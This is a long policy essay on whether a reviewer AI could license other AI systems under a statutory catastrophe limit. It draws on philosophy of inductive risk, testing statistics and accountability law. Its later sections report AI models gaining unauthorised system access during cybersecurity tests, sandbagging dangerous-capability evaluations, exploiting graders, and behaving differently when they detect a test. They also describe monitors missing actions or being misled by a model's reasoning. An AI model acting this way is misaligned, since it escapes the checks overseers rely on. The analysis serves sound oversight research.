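1. A statute forbids the release of any system with more than a 1 in 4,000 annual chance of catastrophe, counting the chance that the reviewer is wrong. All licensed systems together may not exceed 1 in 1,000. The law expires after two years unless the legislature renews it.
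2. A public agency chooses the reviewer AI. It tests several candidates on models with hidden faults, fixes the version it adopts, and keeps a record of every verdict.
3. When A proposes to license a system, the agency publishes A's reasons and the evidence. Anyone may object within 90 days, A must respond to serious objections, and a tribunal of people can set the decision aside.
4. Officials can suspend a licence or withdraw A at any time, and must publish their reasons.

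Model A reports a risk of 1 in 10,000 for model B. The earlier allowance for a 1 per cent chance that A's analysis is unsound raises the figure to about 1 in 5,000, which is within the limit for a single system. Five systems like B would use up the combined limit for all systems, and A would have to refuse a sixth even if it was just as safe.

This scheme has a public grant of power, published grounds and a way to challenge decisions. It could still fail if the tribunal lacked the time to read the material before it, or if A's stated reasons were not the ones that produced its verdict. But a critic would have to show such a failure, not just point out that A is a machine. A's approval stands unless people undo it.

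### Who has accepted the risk

The answer depends on whether the statute says that A *must* license every system within the limits. If it does, A only estimates the risk, compares it with the legal limit and issues the result, because the legislature has already decided that people may run a risk of that size. The view then does amount to saying that the public accepts the risk, although A is more than an adviser, since its finding takes effect without an official adopting it. A separate question is whether lawmakers could write a limit precise enough to leave A so little to decide.

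Suppose the statute says that A *may* license a system within the limits if its benefits justify the risk. A could refuse model B because it mainly writes advertising, and license an equally dangerous system that designs vaccines. A would be weighing lives against benefits, and perhaps no person would have considered whether B in particular was worth the danger. The AI would then be accepting the risk, using the kind of discretion that section 35a withholds from machines in Germany.

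People normally attribute a delegated decision to the body that made it. The FAA, not Congress, certified the 737 MAX, although the FAA's power came from Congress. Lawmakers answer for creating an agency, choosing its limits and failing to correct it, but they don't make each of its decisions. If this is right, the same should hold for A. A defender of human control could say that the legislature is still the real acceptor because A has only the power it was given, but that is also true of the FAA.

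An Australian-style clause would not change this. It could make A's decision legally the minister's, so people would know whom to sue and vote against, but the minister still might not have weighed anything. *Types of Handoff to AIs* offers a more practical test. A decision handoff has happened when the AIs "call the shots and the humans nod along", so that an outsider trying to predict events should mostly look at what the AIs want. The paper compares this to a child king who trusts his grand vizier to manage the kingdom. The vizier governs even though the king may have every legal power to object.

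By this test, A could become the acceptor if officials always agreed with it, even under a statute that made it an adviser. Explicitly authorizing A to decide has an advantage over keeping a human signature for appearance's sake, because lawmakers then have to debate A's power openly and set limits on it.

Under the *may* version, therefore, the legislature accepts a total risk of up to 1 in 1,000 a year, and A accepts particular risks within that total. But A approves every system, so a single flaw in its analysis could affect all five licences. If that happened and each system really had a 1 in 100 annual risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 1 in 20. The statute's average already includes a 1 in 100 chance that the analysis is flawed in this way, but the lawmakers cannot be said to have accepted that possibility unless they knew about it.

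## Whether accepting a risk can be reduced to applying a rule

If a statute requires model A to license every system whose risk is below a fixed limit, someone who thinks no AI may accept a risk could still let A issue the licences, because A would only be measuring. But if measuring a risk already involves deciding whose losses matter more, A would be choosing for other people even under the strictest statute. Supporters and opponents of letting an AI accept risks first disagree about whether measurement involves such decisions. Philosophers of science have debated the same question about human scientists since the 1950s.

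### The cost of being wrong

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the best-known version of the argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner argues that we should require much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so he concludes that scientists make value judgements as part of their scientific work, not just as citizens.

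Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, a term that Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, credits to Carl Hempel. One of Rudner's examples is close to model B. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

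Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* finds the same kind of choice in much earlier steps of research. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Someone who is unsure about a slide still has to classify it. Calling borderline tissue healthy makes dioxin look safer and may leave the public exposed, while calling it cancerous may burden industry with needless rules. Maine weakened its water standards after an industry-funded re-examination of the slides.

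Model A would have to make many judgements of this kind. For example, if B gives a half-useful answer to a question about a pathogen, A must decide whether to count it as a failure, and it can't work that out from a legal limit on the annual chance of catastrophe.

### Reporting the odds and leaving the choice to others

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) argues that scientists can avoid this problem by not accepting hypotheses at all. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor must decide whether to give it to a child, and a vet whether to give it to a pet monkey. The doctor should demand more certainty than the vet, so no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" suits both. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should tell them the probability that the batch is free of live virus and let each decide.

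Suppose the chance of contamination is 1 in 1,000. The vet values a successful vaccination at 1 and counts an infected monkey as a loss of 100. Vaccinating is then worth 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100, or about +0.9, so the vet should go ahead. If the doctor uses the same figures but counts an infected child as a loss of 10,000, the result is about −9, and the doctor should refuse.

On this account, A would report a risk of 1 in 10,000 for model B, and somebody else would decide whether to accept it. If a legislature had set a limit on the risk in advance, it would already have made that decision.

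Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is that high, so the same question arises about whether the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted this among the most serious difficulties for his view, which presupposed a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a hypothesis, and he admitted that such difficulties might be fatal. Douglas thinks that reporting uncertainty moves the value judgement to an earlier step, where it is harder to see. Reporting uncertainty can also be impractical. For instance, researchers who study causes of death often rely on death certificates, and nobody knows how often these are wrong about rare cancers.

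In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She argues that these scientists must make value judgements for deep-seated practical reasons. Model A would be in much the same position as they are.

The regress is often less serious than it sounds. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, it does not matter whether the risk is 1 or 2 in a billion, and an adviser can report a range instead of a single number. The hidden judgements matter when they change the estimate enough to move a system across the limit.

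### How many trials are enough

Suppose the law sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 a year, and testers run *n* trials of model B. Each trial is independent of the others and faithfully represents a year of real use, and B never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

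To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. For 99 per cent confidence, they need about 46,000.

If they have run 35,000, the upper bound is 0.86 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, and B gets its licence. At 99 per cent the bound is 1.3 in 10,000, and B is refused a licence on exactly the same evidence. The two confidence levels produce different mistakes:

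| Confidence level | Clean trials required | Chance that a system exactly at the limit passes | Chance that a system ten times safer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30,000 | 5% | 26% |
| 99% | 46,000 | 1% | 37% |

Passing a dangerous system could kill people, while failing a safe one harms its developer and patients who would have had a new medicine sooner. Choosing between 95 and 99 per cent confidence therefore means deciding whose losses count for more, which statistics can't settle. Rudner quotes a textbook that says the usual levels became established "without any rigid theoretical justification".

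*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests handling uncertainty with conservative assumptions, but warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies unnecessarily.

Lawmakers could answer much of the objection by writing the confidence level into the statute. They could also follow Jeffrey more closely and limit the *expected* failure rate, which requires no confidence level. But the expected rate depends on what the tester assumed before the trials. If the tester assumed that every rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely, about 10,000 trials without a failure would bring the expected rate down to 1 in 10,000. Another standard assumption, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 per cent, requires only about 5,000.

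The statute must also cover inconclusive evidence. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on B's failure rate is 3 in 10,000, so nobody has shown whether B is within the limit. Whether B gets a licence then depends on who has the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a dispute about this. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that models are dangerous, and recommends tests whose results would persuade them and the public to intervene. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, as many high-risk industries do. A legislature can also assign the burden of proof in the statute, but only if it notices the question.

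### Trials that don't represent real use

The arithmetic depends on the trials being independent and representative. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says more generally that conclusions from test results are only as good as the range of conditions tested and cannot guarantee future behaviour.

The assumption fails for systems that can recognise a test. If B behaves well whenever it detects a possible test, 30,000 clean trials show how it behaves when it detects one. Running another 30,000 would lower the calculated bound without making the public any safer. This is already a practical problem, given how often suspicion of a test appeared in the output of Anthropic's November models.

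Trials can also fail to be independent for a more ordinary reason, which is that testers repeat scenarios. Anthropic's behavioural audit of Claude Opus 4.8 used about 1,300 scenarios. If testers ran 30,000 sessions from 1,300 scenarios, and B always did the same thing in the same scenario, they would have only 1,300 independent trials. The upper bound would then be about 1 in 430, not 1 in 10,000.

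A test session also can't easily represent a year of use. If B carries out a million tasks a year and any of them could cause a catastrophe, the limit on the probability of catastrophe for each task is 1 in 10 billion. Showing at 95 per cent confidence that B meets this limit would take 30 billion trials without a catastrophe.

Nobody will establish A's figure for model B by counting, so A has to argue for it from evidence about B's abilities, safeguards and alignment method. A must decide at each step which assumptions are good enough, and a rule about confidence levels covers very little of this reasoning.

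### The same probability and far more deaths

A limit expressed only as a probability also doesn't account for how many people would die. Model B's expected toll is at least one death a year, but with the same 1 in 10,000 probability, it rises to 800,000 a year if the catastrophe kills all 8 billion people. Both events count as catastrophes because the definition sets no maximum number of deaths.

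British safety regulation sets separate limits on the risk to an individual and the risk of a large accident. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public. It also treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. For the UK nuclear industry, Ziosi and colleagues give the same upper limit for individual risk, and 1 in a million as the level below which the risk is broadly acceptable.

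The HSE's societal limit doesn't say what frequency would be tolerable for 10,000 deaths. One simple way to extend it is to reduce the permitted frequency in proportion to the number killed. For an event with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance, the two limits then give very different answers:

| Limit | If the event kills 10,000 people at random | If it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Each person's risk is 1 in 8 billion, far below the limit | Each person's risk is 1 in 10,000, right at the limit |
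| Societal, extended in proportion | 100 times too likely | 80 million times too likely |

Applied alone, the individual limit would permit an annual chance of human extinction as high as 1 in 10,000, which is a strong reason not to copy it into an AI statute.

The societal limit doesn't transfer directly either. The HSE meant it for a single industrial site, where the neighbours are known and an accident leaves most of the country able to help. A model can run in thousands of places with the same flaw in every copy, and most of the people at risk from model B live under other governments. Extending the limit proportionally is also a value choice, because someone who thinks one disaster with 10,000 deaths is worse than 10,000 separate deaths would reduce the permitted frequency more than proportionally.

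Meeting the British limits also doesn't bring automatic permission, because an operator whose risk is below the intolerable level must still reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, which means weighing each further safeguard against its cost. A statute could drop that step by requiring A to license everything below the limit, but if it kept the step, A would have a good deal of weighing to do.

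### Thresholds for AI and who would set them

American aviation has one of the clearest numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that failures preventing continued safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Applying even this limit requires judgement. For example, a fault in the 737 MAX's MCAS software looked much less dangerous to anyone who assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

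AI has no comparable figure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that there are no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable, and argues for tying thresholds to measurable probabilities of harm. According to the paper, California's SB 53 requires developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk. If that is right, developers still choose the thresholds that the state requires.

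A rule's definitions can hide a choice about which risks to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic threat. If a rival's model already enables the same attack, a new model might not cross the threshold, however many people the attack would kill. Ziosi and colleagues warn that comparisons with a moving baseline can let the total risk rise unnoticed, because each new model adds only a little.

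Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers must add a safety margin to their thresholds to allow for errors in the assessment, safeguards that people get around, and improvements in a model's abilities after testing. The code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, reports that the code doesn't define this term and finds no consensus on what the state of the art is.

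Part of the trouble is that the usual methods come from nuclear power and aerospace. Engineers list the ways a reactor can fail, estimate the probability of each component failure, and combine the results. This works if they can list the failures in advance, which Jackson and colleagues doubt anyone can do for a general-purpose AI system. They compare two alternatives. One breaks selected scenarios, such as a cyberattack, into steps and estimates each one. The other uses a Bayesian network, a map of linked events whose probabilities analysts update as evidence comes in. Both could make assumptions easier to see, but where data are missing, analysts have to rely on experts, and well-calibrated estimates are hard to get.

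Jackson and colleagues also say that the technical questions cannot be cleanly separated from questions about who builds and validates the models. This is a reason to doubt that a legislature could set one number and leave the rest to measurement.

Some researchers want the public to help set the criteria, for example through panels with members from different groups. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) support a public role. They surveyed 488 people in Germany about using AI for legal advice and mediation, and found that respondents could identify many risks and benefits and weigh them against each other. They object that EU law leaves risk assessment mostly to companies and doesn't require anyone to consult the people affected. The risks of AI legal advice are far smaller than mass death, but the survey is evidence against the assumption that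 ordinary people can't weigh risks against benefits.

### Sorting decisions by the values in them

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, offers a way to decide how much of this work an AI may do. American law has already found three compromises between the need for expert agencies and the need to control them, he argues, after the arrival of the railways, the Great Depression and modern environmental science. He proposes a fourth for agencies that use AI, and sorts their decisions into three types:

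| Type of decision | Caputo's examples | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Applying fairly definite criteria to many cases | Disability benefits, permits | Match facts to the criteria and explain the results |
| Making technical rules from complex evidence | Air quality standards, drug approvals | Help experts process the evidence and make their judgement easier to audit |
| Trading values against each other | Drug safety against patients' access | Set out the choice for democratic institutions to make |

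He would bar AI from making value trade-offs because they "require democratic legitimation that technical systems, no matter how capable, cannot supply". He calls it "values laundering" when an agency lets an AI settle such a trade-off and presents the result as neutral. He notes that human science advisers have faced the same accusation.

Model B's licence fits partly into each of three rows. Issuing it looks like granting a permit, estimating the risk looks like approving a drug, and choosing the limit is a trade-off between values. A defender of the rule-based scheme can assign each part to its own row and let A do everything except set the limit. Douglas argues that the other two rows also involve value trade-offs whenever someone classifies a borderline result or chooses an assumption.

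Caputo partly accepts this. Under his proposal, an agency would have to put on record how it chose the value-laden settings in its AI system, including the error rates it tolerates. It would also need a new public process if an update in effect changed the rule the system applies. A new version of A that was more lenient about half-useful answers would license more systems even though the statute had not changed, so it should trigger that process. This is close to Rudner's view that scientists could be objective only by being precise about the value judgements they make.

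Setting a standard in public takes time. Caputo reports that recently changing a single number in the American air quality standard for fine particles took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. An AI test procedure could become outdated several times in that period. A limit on how many deaths people will tolerate should last longer, so lawmakers could set the limit and let an agency revise the tests. The agency would then make many of the choices about error.

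The president would also have more control over that agency than in the past, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from presidential dismissal. Courts also increasingly expect Congress to authorize major policy choices clearly, which gives lawmakers another reason to set the limit themselves.

### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement can be tested. Researchers could give the same evidence about a system, and the same statute, to several teams of people and to reviewer AIs from different companies. If they nearly always agreed on whether to license the system, the rule would largely be determining the decision. If they disagreed, as the groups did over the rat livers, researchers would need to find out why. Some differences would disappear once someone corrected a mistake. Others would remain because the teams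 feared different errors, and those would support Rudner.

A quicker check is to change one assumption at a time and see whether the decision changes. Under the illustrative statute's limit of 1 in 4,000 a year, model B gets a licence if there is a 1 per cent chance that A's analysis is unsound. With a 2 per cent chance, the total risk is 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.01, or about 1 in 3,400, and B is refused a licence. No existing test could distinguish 1 per cent from 2, so whoever picks the figure decides whether B is released. If A picks it, A is making that decision as well as measuring the risk.

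Lawmakers could pick the figure themselves, but if they cautiously chose 3 per cent, no system could get a licence. The risk would be at least 0.03 × 0.01, or 3 in 10,000, which is over the limit whatever an assessment of the system found. A could fairly be said to apply a rule if a system's risk stayed well below the limit under every reasonable assumption, but Model B's does not.

A clerk who looks up a tax in a table doesn't decide how much people pay, even if she has to read some smudged figures. German law similarly allows an authority to fully automate a decision only where the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. How much interpretation should count as choosing is a question about values, so no experiment will settle it. Lawmakers would have to answer it before they could say that A merely follows their rule.

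## Whether an AI approval can be checked and reversed in time

A statute that left model A some room to choose would be easier to accept if people could catch A's mistakes and undo them before anyone died. Supporters of authorizing A rely on this, and opponents doubt it would work. Catching a mistake requires a checker who doesn't share A's blind spots and a way to see why A gave its approval, while undoing it requires the power to stop a release and enough time to use it.

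### Reviewers from the same family

Claude models do much of the testing of new Claude models, and critics have objected to this since at least early 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi relays Peter Wildeford's concern that Opus 4.6 itself and other Claude models had done so much of the evaluation. Under time pressure, Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it.

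A reviewer from the same family might favour models in that family, or it might miss the same problems they miss. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test that measured the first problem, in which Claude models graded records of an AI agent at work. In some of the records the agent had done something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions. Anthropic told the grader either that Claude had produced the record or that another company's model had. In fact, a smaller model that was not one of the graders had produced all the records, so any difference in the scores came from what the grader was told.

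Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably higher scores to work it took to be Claude's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in three of the four versions of the test. The difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For an early version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Those results are good evidence against favouritism in the larger models, but the test can't detect a shared blind spot. If no Claude model recognises a certain kind of sabotage, a Claude grader will give the record a good mark under either label, and the measured bias will be zero.

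A second reviewer adds little if it shares most of the first reviewer's blind spots. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous flaws. If their errors are independent, 1 per cent of the flaws get past both. If the second reviewer also misses 80 per cent of the flaws that the first one misses, 8 per cent get past both.

Adding a human doesn't necessarily solve this, because the AI often selects what the human reads. Anthropic wanted to know whether Mythos Preview had deliberately done badly in tests of dangerous abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 records, and a researcher read the 20 it marked as most suspicious, one of which showed real underperformance. The researcher could correct Sonnet's false alarms but had no reason under this procedure to open the other 980 records. Reading some of those at random would improve the check with little extra work. If 1 per cent of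 them hid a problem, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of the problem records about 63 per cent of the time.

### An audit that gave no warning

The best evidence on how well these checks work comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which examined four failures in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error gave them access. They kept to their assigned exercises, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. Even so, it called the incidents serious and more severe than anything in its earlier system cards.

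Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the rules. It built one to measure this failure only after the incidents. In that simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly in roughly 30 per cent. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour outside a simulation.

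Anthropic's risk rating followed the same course. On 24 July, in its card for Claude Opus 5, the company still described the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, as very low. Six days later it disclosed the first three incidents, and by 1 September it had raised the rating to "low". The rating was still "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month.

Anthropic deserves credit for changing the rating. But the fourth incident happened in January and nobody at the company found it until August, so for about seven months every assessment left out a relevant event that was in Anthropic's own records.

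The first search covered about 141,000 records and relied on AI agents, which missed a batch. Anthropic noticed the missing batch while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. This matters for the argument about independence because preparing for an outside investigation exposed the gap before METR had found anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further case as severe. No human team could repeat that review, so confidence in the result depends on Claude not systematically missing this kind of behaviour.

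METR's investigation was initially planned to last eight weeks, with access to the records and to employees who were free to share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic also gave METR the employee-level access that Amodei had promised. METR's check is much more independent than one by another Claude model, but it is small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with what the company produces.

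### Fluent reasons and real ones

Suppose model A publishes a 40-page explanation of why B's alignment method is adequate, and every step is clear and plausible. The explanation satisfies the duty to give reasons only if those steps led A to approve. If A would have approved anyway, the explanation is still a good essay about B, but refuting it does not refute A's actual reasons for approving.

In July, Anthropic said the models in the incidents appeared to have believed they were in a simulation, because they had repeatedly written this in the reasoning they produce before acting. Anthropic withdrew that account in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

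It had changed its view partly because of an experiment in which researchers restarted a model from the middle of an incident, edited the evidence it saw, and checked whether its actions changed. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, its reasoning acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the model had really acted because it believed the systems were simulated, weakening that belief should have made the actions less common.

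Claude Opus 4.7 gave a different result. In its reasoning, it treated the target as a real company that the exercise allowed it to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so its stated assumption did seem to affect its behaviour. Nobody could have distinguished this case from the earlier one by reading the reasoning alone.

#### What written reasoning leaves out

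A model's reasoning could also mislead people if its choice of words encoded hidden information. To check for this, Anthropic trained two copies of an unfinished version of Mythos Preview on reasoning about mathematics problems, one on the original text and the other on a paraphrase that would have removed most such information. The two performed about equally well, so the reasoning on these problems probably meant what it appeared to mean. Anthropic cautions that reasoning in plain language can still omit things a monitor would need to know.

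Its card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that in 0.1 per cent of training episodes, the model's written reasoning showed it trying to work out what would please a grader. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words found signs of exploiting a grader in about 0.5 per cent of sampled episodes, and signs of mere awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent. The tool is imperfect and the 0.5 per cent includes some harmless cases, but the gap still suggests that anyone who reads only the written reasoning sees a fraction of the model's thinking about graders.

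Reading a model's reasoning is still useful. Anthropic tested new monitors that search this reasoning for sabotage and recklessness after the event. They would have caught two of the three incidents it studied in depth, but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat the setting as simulated. Separate monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably.

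Like the persuaded monitor, any reviewer AI that reads another model's explanations may come to share that model's mistakes, even if a different company trained the reviewer. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident piece by piece, without the reasoning that had built up during it, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. A reviewer can therefore gain some independence by looking at the raw evidence before it reads anyone's argument.

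Monitoring also fails if the monitor never receives what it is meant to check. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring over three weeks in July and August. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

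#### Testing A's reasons

The editing experiment suggests a way to test A. If A's report describes a particular audit as decisive, testers can remove the audit from the file, or replace it with a bad result, and run A again. If A approves B in 95 of 100 runs with the real audit and in 93 of 100 with a bad one, the audit was not decisive and the report is wrong.

Nobody can rerun a human committee on altered versions of a file, because its members remember their last decision and will not sit through a hundred hearings. In this respect an AI's reasons could be easier to check than a person's. But the test works only if A treats the altered file as it would treat a real one, and models are increasingly good at recognising tests. The test also has to be part of the public procedure, because a citizen who receives 40 fluent pages but cannot rerun A has no way to tell whether they explain the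 decision.

### What a challenger needs

Someone who thinks the approval of model B was a mistake needs evidence to show it, standing to bring the complaint, time before the harm happens, and a remedy that somebody has the power to order. How much of this exists depends on who approved B:

| | Developer approves | Agency approves | A approves inside a company | A approves under the illustrative statute |
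|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What the company publishes or shows to assessors it has chosen | A public record, though much of it comes from the developer | A's report, if the company releases it | A's reasons, the evidence and a record of every verdict |
| Standing | Mostly people already harmed, or a state's lawyers | Anyone may comment; people harmed by the decision may sue | The same as for the developer | Anyone may object |
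| Time | None guaranteed before release | A comment period before the decision | None guaranteed | 90 days |
| Remedy | Damages or a court order, usually afterwards | A court can set the licence aside | Only what the company could be made to do | A tribunal can set the decision aside |

The two private columns are almost the same, so most of the difference comes from the law, not from whether a machine approved. In the agency column, an approval may be hard to challenge because American federal courts usually require a challenger to show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent. A person whose annual chance of being killed by B is 1 in 8 billion might never get a hearing. The illustrative statute therefore sends objections to a tribunal that anyone can approach.

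#### What outsiders found at Google DeepMind

A safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 shows how much a challenger can do with little more than evidence. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, because this would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a working knowledge of its own circumstances. Tests indicated that Gemini did not meet this standard.

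In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) set out to prove the safety case wrong. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft, but the team otherwise worked from public documents.

Two past software failures suggest that a misaligned AI might do great damage without being especially stealthy. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases someone with privileged access made a change without hiding anything, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

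Barrett and colleagues also judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model performed as well as it could in the tests. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

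The most telling gap in the safety case was that it never defined "severe harm". DeepMind had written elsewhere that this was "the purview of society" rather than the company's decision. That is a reasonable view of who should accept a risk, but society had no procedure for deciding, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

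The reviewers stress that such gaps are typical of the field and praise DeepMind for publishing at all, but they could not establish whether the safety case played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini. They had no right to an answer, could not hold the company to a deadline and had no power to stop anything. Their review appeared in April 2026, ten months after the date on the model's documentation.

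#### Too late to matter

The review took about four person-months for a single round of criticism, with no reply from the company. Six people working full time could do that in about three weeks, well within a 90-day objection period. But speed is one of the main reasons to use a reviewer AI. If A approved 50 systems in a quarter, the same scrutiny would take 200 person-months, and most approvals would stand because nobody had time to examine them.

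Developers sometimes allow far less time than that. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first review of this kind, before making an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to its staff.

The value of a late challenge depends on the harm. If B's risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is spread evenly, the first 90 days carry a risk of about 1 in 40,000, and a tribunal that withdrew B on day 90 would still prevent three quarters of the first year's risk. If A's analysis was unsound and the true risk is 1 in 100 a year, the first 90 days carry a risk of about 1 in 400.

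Some releases cannot be undone. If someone copies B's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and runs them on other computers, setting aside the licence will not switch those copies off. An appeal also cannot help anyone B has already killed. For harm of this kind, the right to challenge is valuable only if it comes before release and suspends the release until someone rules on the objection. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic assesses reversible threats from its internal use of models separately from irreversible ones.

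Giving regulators the power to suspend AI systems may be politically possible. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting regulators block commercial releases, internal deployment and even training if they find the risk unacceptable. This would provide a timely remedy, but affected people would still need a way to make regulators use it.

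### Reports from the public after release

Some problems appear only once many people are using a system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it was flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI, which had not foreseen this, withdrew the update about a week later.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that the system worked in that case because the problem affected almost everyone and made for entertaining posts. Posts about a duller failure that hurt only a small group might never spread. The paper proposes a permanent channel where people report bad experiences with a particular AI system. An administrator combines the reports to look for patterns, and certain patterns lead to action. The American system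 for reporting vaccine side effects works like this. One report proves little, but an unusual number of reports of the same side effect prompts an investigation. Dai and colleagues know of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

The developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body such as a government agency or a charity could run the channel. A developer can act fastest, but it would also be deciding how many complaints about its own product are too many.

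Developers have begun to publish more between releases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several kinds of minor misbehaviour, some of it involving US government websites. The company says the known cases had minimal effects, and it notified each agency. Such reports give challengers evidence, but only of what the company has noticed and chosen to describe.

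Public reports can help prevent a catastrophe only if smaller failures come first. Suppose the flaw in B causes visible minor incidents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning into a catastrophe, and the administrator acts after 50 reports. If people report every incident, the chance of a catastrophe before the administrator acts is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. If they report one in ten, it takes about 500 incidents to reach 50 reports, and the chance rises to about 39 per cent. Most of the people B could kill have never used it, so they would have nothing to report before the catastrophe.

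### How legitimate people find AI decisions

People might be expected to reject decisions that nobody can check or reverse. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested something close to this in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020). Their online experiment with 572 participants compared decisions made by EU politicians alone, by an AI system alone, and by both together. People saw the politicians alone as the most open to citizens' participation. They rated the mixed arrangement no differently from the politicians alone on the quality of the process and its results. They tended to see decisions by the AI alone as illegitimate.

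The result fits the intuition that AI may advise but not rule. It is weak evidence about model B because the experiment concerned ordinary EU policy, not a risk of mass death, and attitudes may have changed since 2020.

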